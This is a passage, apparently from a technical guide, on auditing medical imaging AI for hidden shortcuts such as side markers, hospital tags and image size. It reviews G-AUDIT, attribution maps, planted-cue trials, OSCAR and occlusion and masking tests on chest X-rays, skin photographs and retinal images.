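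The image model could have reached 0.80 from the lungs alone, so the baseline doesn't show that the model uses the projection. Calculating the model's AUC separately for AP and PA views is a useful next step, because projection can't help rank patients who all had the same view. A large drop within both groups would strengthen the suspicion, although bedside images are also often harder to read. Some metadata are legitimate evidence. A doctor would consider a patient's age when judging a mole, so inferring age from the skin is not necessarily a flaw in a model.

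### Auditing the dataset before training

A metadata baseline doesn't test whether a model could recover the attribute from the image. G-AUDIT, a tool built by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), measures both how informative an attribute is and how visible it is. The primary paper, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), applied the tool to skin photographs, doctors' notes and intensive care records. The tool drew press coverage in the summer of 2026, including ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*.

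The tool gives each recorded attribute *A* two scores. The first, *utility*, is the mutual information H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*), which measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*. In the invented dataset above, knowing the projection lowers the uncertainty about pneumonia from 0.610 to 0.524 bits, so the utility is 0.086 bits. Drenkow and colleagues also rescale the figure and correct it for chance, so their values are not directly comparable with this one. An attribute with a small utility can still support an AUC of 0.74, as it does in this example.

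*Detectability* measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The auditor splits the dataset into parts, trains a network to predict the attribute using all but one part, and applies it to the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every image a prediction from a network that never trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between these predictions and the attribute's true values.

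This procedure needs to control for the diagnosis, as Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) showed in *Data AUDIT* with an earlier version of the tool. They invented an attribute that had no effect on the images and assigned it more often to malignant moles. Networks still predicted the attribute better than chance, because they could recognise malignancy and guess from that. Once the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, the attribute no longer appeared to be visible in the images. G-AUDIT controls for the diagnosis by training separate networks on malignant and benign images, so that it can't help either network.

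Drenkow and colleagues took their skin photographs from the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, a public collection, leaving out images with missing records. They reduced the labels to malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
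| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, image height and image width had the highest scores on both measures. It is surprising that height and width were so detectable, because the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before training. Something else in the picture must reveal the original size, and Drenkow and colleagues suggest that size is a proxy for the camera or the clinic. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the riskiest attributes in this dataset.

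To express utility in terms of AUC, the researchers added an artificial mark that a network can always detect. They trained disease models with different correlations between the mark and the diagnosis, then tested them on images where the correlation was reversed. For a mark about as informative as the year or image size, the AUC fell by roughly 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because real cues are harder to detect and their correlation with the diagnosis rarely reverses completely at a new hospital.

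The press accounts illustrate the tool with two clinics that used different cameras, and one clinic often put rulers in its photographs. The ISIC 2019 audit did not include rulers as an attribute, but the 2023 study did, using 7,387 images from another skin collection, HAM10000. Pavlak and colleagues ranked the source of the image as the greatest concern, ahead of skin type, rulers and purple ink. Winkler and colleagues' experiments show that rulers and ink can badly mislead a classifier, so a low-ranked cue can still be harmful.

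In the 2023 study, the researchers also tested the screening with planted artefacts. The tool correctly identified the artefact as visible in 32 of 36 combinations of artefact and correlation with the diagnosis. The four misses all involved very light image compression, which barely affected the disease models (their mean AUC changed by 0.0003). The tool also detected some noise that people can't see. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage.

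Drenkow and colleagues argue that their procedure, G-AUDIT, would have found the chest drain problem automatically. This is true only if the dataset records which patients have drains, and ChestX-ray14 doesn't, so a radiologist had to label them by hand. G-AUDIT is good at checking every attribute that a dataset records, including ones nobody suspected. But it assesses a risk in the data, not the behaviour of a particular model, and someone with medical knowledge still has to decide which flagged attributes are legitimate evidence.

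### How attribution maps are made

Attribution maps don't need a recorded attribute, so auditors often use them to look for unrecorded cues. Most maps belong to one of two families.

A gradient-based map starts from the model's score for one answer, such as "pneumonia". The software works backwards through the network to calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels by the size of that effect. Several methods refine this idea:

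- SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image with random noise added.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network, which gives sharper maps.
- Integrated Gradients follows a path from a blank image *x′* to the real image *x* and adds up the gradients on the way. The value for pixel *i* is (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*α*, where *f* is the score.
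- Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, which holds a stack of coarse grids that each respond to a different pattern. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together, keeps the positive values and stretches the result to the size of the image. Its maps are therefore blurry.

A plain gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, which can be misleading. If the evidence is so strong that the score has levelled off, making a letter slightly fainter doesn't change the score, and the letter may look unimportant even though the model relies on it.

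A Shapley-based map instead compares the model's outputs when parts of the image are visible and when they are hidden. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payment fairly among players who earned it together. Suppose a model's probability of pneumonia is 0.1 when the lungs and the letter are both hidden, 0.5 with only the lungs visible, 0.7 with only the letter visible and 0.9 with both. Revealing the letter before the lungs adds 0.6, and revealing it after them adds 0.4, so the letter's Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The same calculation gives the lungs 0.3. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

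This method handles redundant evidence well. If the lungs alone and the letter alone each raise the probability to 0.9, removing either one from the full image doesn't change the probability, but each has a Shapley value of 0.4. Calculating exact values can take a lot of computation. An image cut into 16 pieces has 65,536 combinations of visible and hidden pieces, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample. The result also depends on what replaces the hidden pieces.

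### Trials with planted cues

Nobody knows in advance what a correct map looks like for a real model. Researchers can address this by planting a cue in the training data and confirming that the model relies on it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested models for reliance on planted cues, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class, for example hands from children before puberty. They then added the same cue to clean images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as relying on the cue if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the class with the planted cue, and as normal if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

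The researchers compared maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Their rule of thumb was that 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. If a model relies on the tag, an ideal map would highlight only the tag.

| Maps compared | Useful result | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
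|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant model on tagged images, with the ideal map | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag-reliant and normal models, on untagged images | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag-reliant and normal models, on tagged images | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal model on tagged images, with the ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it (first row), but also when the model ignored it (last row). With plain gradients, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the one that didn't. An auditor who saw a highlighted tag could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model relied on it. Guided backpropagation was the best at highlighting a known tag but also the most prone to false alarms. Every method did poorly on the blurred background, even when the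 researchers knew what to look for.

The second row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and inspects only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps don't reveal the problem in this situation. Their scores support this less clearly, because a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 means that the two models' maps differed considerably. But an auditor can't identify the cue from a difference alone, and usually has no normal model for comparison.

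The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the classifier's predictions. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, participants who hadn't heard about possible cues gave a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without one. The explanations may have made people slightly warier, but not enough to reject the classifier.

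Among participants who knew about possible cues, the median rating was still 3 with SmoothGrad. It fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user specifies through examples. TCAV can therefore confirm a suspicion about ink or tags only if someone already has one. The participants were not radiologists judging X-rays, so their ratings are only indirect evidence about medical audits.

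Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see in them. They also criticised the similarity scores. In their simple test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the first row of the table, and perfect maps scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the score probably depends on how researchers scale the maps, which makes its absolute values hard to interpret.

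Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second network. For each kind of planted cue, the team trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. They trained the second network on maps from 70 models of each kind, then had it classify each map from the remaining 60 models by whether the model used the shortcut. With Integrated Gradients, its accuracy was 72% to 83% on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other, depending on the cue, compared with 50% for guessing.

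On the second set, it was almost as accurate with pictures without the cue, from a class unrelated to it. A person sees nothing suspicious in those maps. Even perfect maps shouldn't reveal the shortcut for these pictures, because both kinds of model should be using the shape. Learning a shortcut seems to have changed the models' maps in some broader way that the second network could detect.

This is a good answer to the claim that maps lack the information, but it doesn't give an auditor a usable method. The second network had 140 example models with known status, each trained either with or without the same planted cue. An auditor who has one medical model and doesn't know the cue has no such set of examples.

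A later trial on chest X-rays had more favourable results. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) added three types of artificial cue and tested five methods for explaining an already trained model, along with Attri-Net, a classifier that creates a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on that map. SHAP and Attri-Net did best, and the researchers concluded that both could reliably identify faulty behaviour. The same group developed Attri-Net, so an independent replication would be valuable.

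A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. Its model produces a typical map for each disease as well as maps of single images. The text was clearly legible in the typical map for enlarged hearts and faintly visible in the one for edema (fluid in the lungs), although the text had not been linked to edema. The paper attributes this to the two conditions often occurring together. A map for a whole disease helps auditors find unknown cues because they don't have to happen to pick an image that contains one. But the cue will be readable in the map only if it appears in roughly the same place in each image.

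The trials contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The methods worked best on visible objects in fixed places, and when a person or a second network already had some information about the cue. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test Shapley-based maps, so their poor results for gradients are compatible with SHAP's good result. None of the trials shows that a person can reliably discover a diffuse, unsuspected cue by looking at maps of an ordinary classifier.

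### Comparison with radiologists' outlines

Another way to judge maps is to compare them with the regions that radiologists draw. In a 2022 paper, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven map methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, on chest X-rays. They measured how much each map overlapped with radiologists' outlines of the disease and whether its brightest point fell inside them. Other radiologists outlined the same images as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods were significantly worse than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small findings and those with complicated shapes, and did better when the model was more confident.

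When a heat map poorly matches the radiologists' outline, the map may misrepresent a model that uses the right region, or it may correctly represent a model that uses something else. The comparison can't distinguish these cases, because the radiologists outlined the disease and not the evidence the model used. It does show that clinicians shouldn't treat a heat map as an outline of the disease. It also shows that bright areas outside the region are common enough to give an auditor only weak evidence of a shortcut.

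### Replacing inspection with measurement

People who look at maps one at a time may notice the striking ones and forget the rest. OSCAR, a method from King's College London and the University of Warwick, instead uses a calculation over the whole test set. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares three models: the one under audit, a baseline trained on balanced data, and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex.

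The method divides every image into the same regions, which can be squares in a grid, areas that follow the typical edges in the images or, for brain scans, 95 regions from an anatomical atlas. For each model and image, the software averages the map within each region and ranks the regions by importance. Each region's median rank over all images then gives one ranking per model.

If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the sex model. But the rankings might also agree because both models use the middle of the chest, as any model would. OSCAR therefore removes the part of each ranking that the balanced baseline can predict and correlates what remains. A partial correlation near 1 means that the audited model departs from the baseline in the same regions as the sex model.

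In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to detect effusion using 10,000 chest X-rays. All but 25 of the women had effusion, and only 25 of the men did. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 with one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 with another, depending on how they divided the images, and it fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. The measure responded to the strength of the shortcut. Maps inspected by eye had not reliably done so in the planted-cue trials.

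The experiment also shows why finding an attribute inside a model isn't enough to establish that the model relies on it. A simple classifier predicted sex from the internal features of the most biased model with an AUC of 0.924, and from those of the balanced model with an AUC of 0.909. Yet the biased model was much less accurate for its worst-served group of patients.

OSCAR's maps of where the shortcut lies have weaker support. If the maps are right, reducing the influence of the marked regions should improve accuracy for the group on which the model performs worst. In photographs of faces, where the task was to identify hair colour and the shortcut was gender, this group's accuracy rose from 21% to 75% with one design. For chest X-rays, it rose only from 26% to 30% with the same design and fell slightly with the other. Achara and colleagues suggest that effusions vary too much in position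 for a fixed set of regions to work.

The method also needs roughly aligned images, enough data to train a balanced baseline, and maps that represent the model faithfully. Its *p*-values come from shuffling the regions at random, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are, because neighbouring regions of a smooth map tend to have similar scores. OSCAR solves the problem of subjective inspection, but it can't find unknown cues because somebody must name and record an attribute before OSCAR can test it.

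Clustering can help find unknown cues. Software groups the maps of many images by similarity, and a person looks for groups that share an odd feature, such as a bright corner. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls methods global if they characterise a model's general behaviour and local if they explain a single decision. A global method can reveal a rare behaviour even if no single map looks alarming.

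Reveal2Revise builds such a search into a cycle. The user looks for suspicious patterns in a model's explanations, labels the images and features involved, corrects the model and then checks it again. Labelling is the slow part because it needs medical experts. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) adds semi-automated steps that use the model's internal features to suggest which images contain the cue and where it is, so experts have less to mark by hand. The developers applied the cycle to four medical datasets with planted and naturally occurring artefacts, and report that it found and reduced the models' reliance on them. An auditor who isn't allowed to change the model can still use the search and labelling steps, because most later tests require images sorted by whether they contain a cue.

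### What a map can establish

A map can lead an auditor to suspect a specific cue, as the bright text and corners did in the COVID-19 audit. To make the map as informative as possible, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected cue and computing the map for the answer the cue favours. For the digital side marker, an auditor would use X-rays with digital letters and compute the map for the "pneumonia" score. Maps of other images may look normal even if the model depends on the letter.

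A map cannot prove that a cue determines the model's answer, because maps from the normal models in the planted-cue trials also showed a bright tag. Maps also cannot rule out reliance on a cue, since it may be as diffuse as the photoacoustic fingerprints or absent from the images the auditor viewed. For each suspected cue, the auditor should therefore write down which images contain it and how the answer should change without it, then remove it and run the model again.

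## Occlusion tests

The simplest way to remove a suspected cue is to cover it. An occlusion test can also cover the relevant region, which auditors can do without suspecting a particular cue.

### The procedure

The auditor runs the model on each original image and on four altered versions. One version hides the relevant region, and another hides everything else. A third uses a control mask to hide an equal area elsewhere. The last is blank, which reveals the model's default answer.

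Suppose a model correctly answers "pneumonia" on 200 X-rays. Hiding the region changes 70 of the answers (35%), and the control mask changes 50 (25%). The region therefore accounts for an excess of only 10 percentage points, because a black rectangle can change this model's answers even when it doesn't cover the region. Without the control, the auditor would conclude that the region decided 35% of the answers.

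Lotfinia and colleagues used two control masks for each image, one mirrored onto the other side of the chest and one in the corner farthest from the finding. A mirrored mask may cover the heart, or disease in the other lung. A corner is often already black, so a black rectangle changes little there, but the rectangle may also hide the side marker, which is the kind of cue the audit is meant to detect. Results for the two positions are therefore more informative when reported separately.

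The auditor should record the model's score as well as its answer. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) measures a cue's effect as Δ = *z*(*x*) − *z*(*x* without the cue), where *z* is the score for the original answer before the model converts it into a probability.

### Retrained and finished models

Researchers use masked images either to train a new model or to test a finished one, and the two methods are easy to confuse. Training a new model on masked images shows how much information about the label is available outside the region. The new model has to learn from whatever remains visible, including evidence the original model may have ignored. Running a finished model on masked images tests what that model uses, but it may fail because the images look strange, even if it never relied on the hidden part.

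Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, did both with photographs from a Belgian eye clinic. One task was to estimate the ratio of the cup's height to the disc's, which rises as glaucoma destroys nerve tissue. The researchers covered the disc, which on average takes up 23% of the image's height, with black circles of up to 60% of the image's width.

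The original network explained 77% of the variation in the ratio on whole images, but only 17% when the largest circle covered the disc. A network trained on images covered in this way explained 37%. An auditor who tested only the original network would have underestimated the information available outside the disc.

The original network explained none of the variation when the circle was 20% of the image's width, which was worse than its result with the 60% circle. The 60% circle hides everything the 20% circle hides and more, so lost evidence cannot explain why the smaller circle lowered performance more. A black circle about the size of the optic disc may have resembled a disc with an extreme cup. Whatever the cause, the drop in an already trained model's performance measures its reaction to the mask as well as its need for the hidden evidence.

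### Early studies with the disease hidden

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) gradually removed the signs that dermatologists use. They first blacked out the lesion, leaving a silhouette that still showed the shape of its border. Then they covered the silhouette with a black box, whose size still indicated the lesion's size. Finally, they enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels, or about 70% of the 299 by 299 image. They trained and tested new networks on each version.

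On 2,594 images from the ISIC archive, the AUC was 0.863 with whole images and 0.711 with the largest box. Networks trained on these images and tested on a teaching atlas scored 0.715 with the largest box, so the information outside the lesion was not specific to one collection. The researchers noted that the networks had outperformed dermatologists, whose AUC on a published benchmark was 0.67. But the dermatologists had judged different images, so the figures are not directly comparable.

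The test did not reveal what the networks had used. For a follow-up paper, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila labelled seven kinds of artefact by hand, including rulers, ink and hair. Each correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. The researchers suggest that many weak cues may add up or, more probably, that the networks used differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see.

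The COVID-19 datasets had a more obvious problem. The COVID-19 X-rays usually came from a separate collection, so a network could identify them by recognising the source. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested how well a network could recognise the source with most of the lungs hidden. They resized each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and blacked out a central square of 300 pixels. They then trained AlexNet, an early image network, to identify which of four collections the X-ray came from.

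The AUC for separating the COVID-19 collection from each of the other three was 0.928, 0.987 and 0.993. In another run, with a 240-pixel square over the centre, the researchers evened out the contrast and cropped the X-rays to similar proportions, because the network might have recognised some collections by these features. The AUCs fell only slightly, to 0.921, 0.957 and 0.974. If every COVID-19 case in a dataset comes from one collection, a network that separates the collections this well would appear to detect COVID-19 equally well.

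In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks to distinguish COVID-19 X-rays from others, again with the centre hidden. The other X-rays came from three collections, and each collection in turn was kept for testing while the other two were used for training. The AUC fell to 0.68 and 0.62 with two of the test collections. With the third, a collection of children's X-rays, it was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how the researchers divided the COVID-19 images. A value below 0.5 means the networks tended to rate the children's X-rays as more likely to show COVID-19 than the real cases. The networks had apparently learned to recognise the two training collections and labelled nearly everything else as COVID-19.

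Maguolo and Nanni trained their own networks on masked images, so their results show that published models could have scored well without the lungs, but don't show whether those models ignored the lungs. The University of Washington audit, which swapped text markers between X-rays, later provided direct evidence that such models respond to cues outside the lungs. Maguolo and Nanni also point out that their square hid any source information in the centre of the image. Their AUCs are therefore a minimum for how well a network can recognise the source.

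A model that performs well without the relevant region may be using real signs of disease elsewhere in the image rather than a shortcut. For glaucoma detection, Hemelings and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.94 with whole photographs and about 0.88 after retraining with a 60% circle covering the disc. On an external public dataset, the same occlusion lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.80. Glaucoma thins the layer of nerve fibres around the disc, and heat maps of the retrained networks highlighted the sectors where this layer is thickest.

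Age could instead explain the network's performance, because retinal photographs contain information about age and glaucoma is more common in older people. Based on the proportions given in the paper, ranking patients by five broad age bands would yield an AUC of about 0.78. The researchers argue that age played a limited role because the network's performance exceeded the correlation of 0.56 between age and glaucoma. But correlations and AUCs are on different scales, so this comparison doesn't show that age's role was limited.

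The results for the cup-to-disc ratio are better evidence of real signs outside the disc. Age explained only about 8% of the ratio's variation (a correlation of 0.29), while the retrained network explained 37%. Hemelings and colleagues ran these tests before any clinical use and later transferred the two models trained on whole images to a company, Mona.health.

### Five masking strategies

The skin study and the COVID-19 study tested networks only on the kind of image they had trained on. Sourget and colleagues combined this design with tests of finished models. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and trained networks to detect five conditions on each of five versions:

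- the whole image
- the image with the lungs hidden along their outline
- the image with a box hiding the lungs
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the box around the lungs

The results for effusion were as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five versions | The same version | 0.85–0.93 |
| Whole images | Lungs hidden along the outline | 0.86 |
| Whole images | Only the lungs, along the outline | 0.47 |
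| Whole images | Only the box around the lungs | 0.91 |
| Birth year, sex and projection | The same records, without images | 0.72 |

For all five conditions, the networks trained on whole images did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. The metadata baselines ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. Even for pneumonia, networks trained and tested with the box over the lungs reached at least 0.74. The margins of an X-ray therefore contain more information about the diagnosis than age, sex and projection do, though some of that information may reflect other facts about the patient or the hospital.

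The researchers then gradually widened the masks for the networks trained on whole images. When the masks hid the lungs, the AUC for most conditions fell most sharply only once they covered most of the image. The AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until nothing was visible. When the researchers started with only the lungs visible, the AUC approached its value for whole images only after they had extended the visible area well beyond the lungs.

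A radiology resident with five years of experience read 75 images, three for each combination of condition and version. The images with hidden lungs contained 35 instances of the conditions, and the resident found only two, both in images masked along the outline. This suggests that the networks were mostly using something other than the signs a doctor would recognise. However, there was only one reader, who also found whole images difficult without knowing the projection, so the masks may not explain every miss. The networks may also have detected real signs of disease that are too faint for a person to see.

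The researchers expected shortcuts to fail on X-rays from another source, ChestX-ray14. The AUC for effusion on these X-rays was 0.72 for networks trained on whole images and 0.58 for networks trained on images with a box over the lungs. But the researchers tested both groups on whole images, and the second group had been trained only on covered ones. Its lower score could reflect either a shortcut that failed to transfer or the switch from covered to whole images.

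The same experiment on 1,345 retinal photographs gave very different results. Networks trained and tested on whole photographs had an AUC of 0.68 for glaucoma. With the optic disc hidden, the AUC was 0.58 when the mask followed the disc's outline and 0.44 when it was a box, which is close to chance. With only the disc visible, the AUC was 0.78 with the outline and 0.64 with the box. These results suggest that the networks needed the disc, as they should, but a further test of the masks made this conclusion much less certain.

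### When the mask gives away the answer

Sourget and colleagues enlarged the disc masks for patients with one diagnosis and left the others unchanged. For networks trained on only the disc, the AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there at larger ones. The networks were responding to the size of the visible area, though the ring of retina that a larger mask reveals around the disc may also have contributed. The AUC of 0.78 with the original masks may therefore reflect disc size as well as signs of disease inside the disc.

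The skin studies allow an estimate of how much a mask can reveal. In their follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues replaced the skin around each lesion with the corresponding part of an average training image. When they also blacked out the lesion, the images differed only in the shape, size and position of the black area.

| What the mask hides | AUC with the real skin | AUC with the average background |
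|---|---|---|
| Lesion, silhouette visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Lesion, covered by a box | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Lesion, covered by a box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

The AUC in the right-hand column should be 0.5 if the mask reveals nothing. The silhouette alone reached 0.727, partly because an irregular border is a real sign of melanoma. Even the largest box revealed some information, probably because its position followed the lesion and the researchers enlarged it for the biggest lesions. The real skin raised the AUC by only 0.05 to 0.11 over the mask alone. The 2019 study also tested completely black images, which gave an AUC of 0.5, but this check cannot detect information leaking through the mask because all the masks are the same.

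Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the problem a mathematical form. For a label *C*, a mask *M* and a masked image *x′*, the information that the masked image contains about the label is

I(*x′*; *C*) = I(*C*; *x′* | *M*) + I(*C*; *M*) − I(*C*; *M* | *x′*).

The auditor wants to measure the first term on the right, the information the visible pixels add once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would add to the masked image. If the fill is a distinctive colour, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and all of the mask's information counts towards the result.

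This leak can be large. Rong and colleagues used attribution maps to mask small photographs of ten kinds of object, then trained a network on the masks alone. The network identified the object almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs. These masks followed the objects' features closely, so plain boxes around medical findings should leak less.

Trained models can also recognise an object from the shape of its mask. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) tested models on ordinary photographs with the object hidden. For objects with distinctive shapes, such as sunglasses, black and grey fills lowered accuracy much less than a masking method that depends less on the outline, because the silhouette was still recognisable.

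Software that draws masks automatically can also let in cues that the masks are meant to exclude. *Look at What Matters* (2026) examined models that grade diabetic eye disease and use a brightness threshold to separate the round photograph from its black background. A white marker in the corner passed the threshold, and the share of its area that the software counted as part of the eye rose from 0.3% to 69.6%. Keeping only the largest connected bright area almost entirely removed the marker's effect on the grades.

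A good control for all these leaks is to train a small model on the masks alone and report its AUC beside the main result. Auditors can also reduce them by using boxes of one size in one place, if the region's position allows it, or by varying the masks at random. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) describes a system that learned to encode the identity of handwritten digits in its choice of mask, with hardly any of the digit's pixels visible. Opening random rectangles in the masks lowered accuracy to about 33% for some digits. When the researchers used these openings throughout training, the system mostly revealed the digits themselves, and its average accuracy stayed above 93%.

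### Disease beyond the outline

The effusion results from PadChest may reflect detection of the fluid itself or reliance on other features in the image. Hiding the lungs can leave some of the fluid around them visible, and showing only the lungs can hide it. The rise from 0.47 to 0.91 when the researchers showed the whole box fits either explanation, because the box can contain a tube, the heart or the edge of the diaphragm as well as the fluid.

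Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, compared tight and loose lung masks on 10,486 X-rays. They expanded the lung outlines by 15 pixels for the tight mask and 50 for the loose one, then trained new networks on each version. Tight masks consistently made the networks worse at detecting abnormalities, and loose masks recovered part of the loss. The area near the lungs therefore contains useful information, but the experiment does not show whether that information reflects disease or a shortcut.

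Hiding a larger region reduces the ambiguity. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) draws a single boundary around the lungs and heart, as if stretching a rubber band around them. It extends the boundary below the lungs by 4% of the image's height, then widens it by 2.5% of the image's size. Hiding this region removes more of the fluid at the base of the lungs than hiding the lungs alone, so if a model still detects effusion, that is much stronger evidence that it uses a cue outside the region. But a test that shows only this region cannot rule out that a model uses the drains, wires or pacemakers inside it.

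### When either part is enough

Hiding one part of an image at a time misses a cue if the rest of the image is enough to produce the same answer. Suppose a model's score for pneumonia is −3 (a probability of 0.05) with no evidence, and 2 (a probability of 0.88) with a white patch in the lung, a digital side marker or both. When both are present, hiding either one leaves the score at 2, so the test misses the model's reliance on the marker even if it records the score and not just the answer.

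The remedy is to combine tests that hide one part of the image with tests that keep only one part. The next table gives the probability of pneumonia output by each of five hypothetical models, all of which answer Yes on the whole image.

| What is visible | Uses the region | Uses the outside | Either is enough | Needs both | Always Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
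| Only the outside | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Only the region | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

Showing only the relevant region distinguishes a model that uses only the rest of the image from one that can answer from either part. Hiding the region does not, because both models can still answer. A blank image then identifies a model that always answers Yes, which would otherwise appear able to answer from either part.

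In some models the two sources add up instead. If the lung and the marker each add 5 to a starting score of −3, the whole image scores 7, a probability of 0.999. Hiding either one lowers the score by 5, to 2, but lowers the probability by only 0.12, to 0.88, and leaves the answer unchanged. The score is therefore worth recording, although it does not help with the first model, where it did not change.

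The area outside the relevant region may contain several cues, such as a marker and a chest drain, that are each enough to produce the model's prediction. Hiding only one of them would then leave the prediction unchanged. The auditor can instead hide the whole image and reveal one cue at a time, which takes ten tests for ten cues. This finds every cue that is enough alone but misses cues that work only in combination. Testing all combinations of ten cues would take 1,024 versions of each image. Shapley-based maps estimate each cue's average effect across such combinations.

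In the PadChest results, the networks trained on whole images detected effusion both with the lungs hidden (0.86) and with only the box visible (0.91). This suggests redundancy but doesn't demonstrate it, because both versions show the space inside the box but outside the lung outline, and the same evidence in that space could explain both results. A test that demonstrates redundancy must use two visible areas with no pixels in common.

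In the glaucoma study from Belgium, networks trained on only the area surrounding the optic disc had an AUC of about 0.88, and networks trained on a circle containing the disc did about as well as those trained on whole photographs. Both regions therefore contain information about glaucoma. These results don't show whether a single trained network could use either region. Testing that would require showing the same network only the disc and, separately, only the surroundings.

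### What to put in the hole

A mask has to replace the hidden pixels with something, and the choice of replacement affects the result. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave ResNet-50, a convolutional network, ordinary photographs with small patches blacked out. Its answers changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first. Many of the new answers were "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", which suit a pattern of black squares better than the original photograph.

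The same problem affected LIME, a popular method that explains a model's answer by hiding parts of the image. When the researchers ran it with eight different fill colours, the explanations for ResNet-50 agreed with one another only a little more than random explanations did. The chest and eye studies above also used convolutional networks with black masks, so their tests of finished models are open to this objection.

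Training a network on images with random patches missing made it much less sensitive to the masks. A developer can do this before an audit, but an outside auditor usually has to test the product as it is. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process each as a token, so Jain and colleagues instead deleted the tokens for the hidden patches. The transformer mostly kept its original answer, or gave a related one, even with large parts of the image missing. Deleting tokens requires access to the model's internal processing, which a product that accepts only complete images would not allow.

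For other models, the auditor has to choose a fill.

| Fill | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another single colour | Removes all detail | Looks unlike the training images and exposes the mask's shape; on an X-ray, black can resemble air |
| Blur | Keeps the overall brightness | Leaves large signs visible, such as a white area of fluid |
| Interpolation from neighbouring pixels | Hides the edge of the mask fairly well | Produces unnaturally smooth tissue and can spread disease from the edge into the hole |
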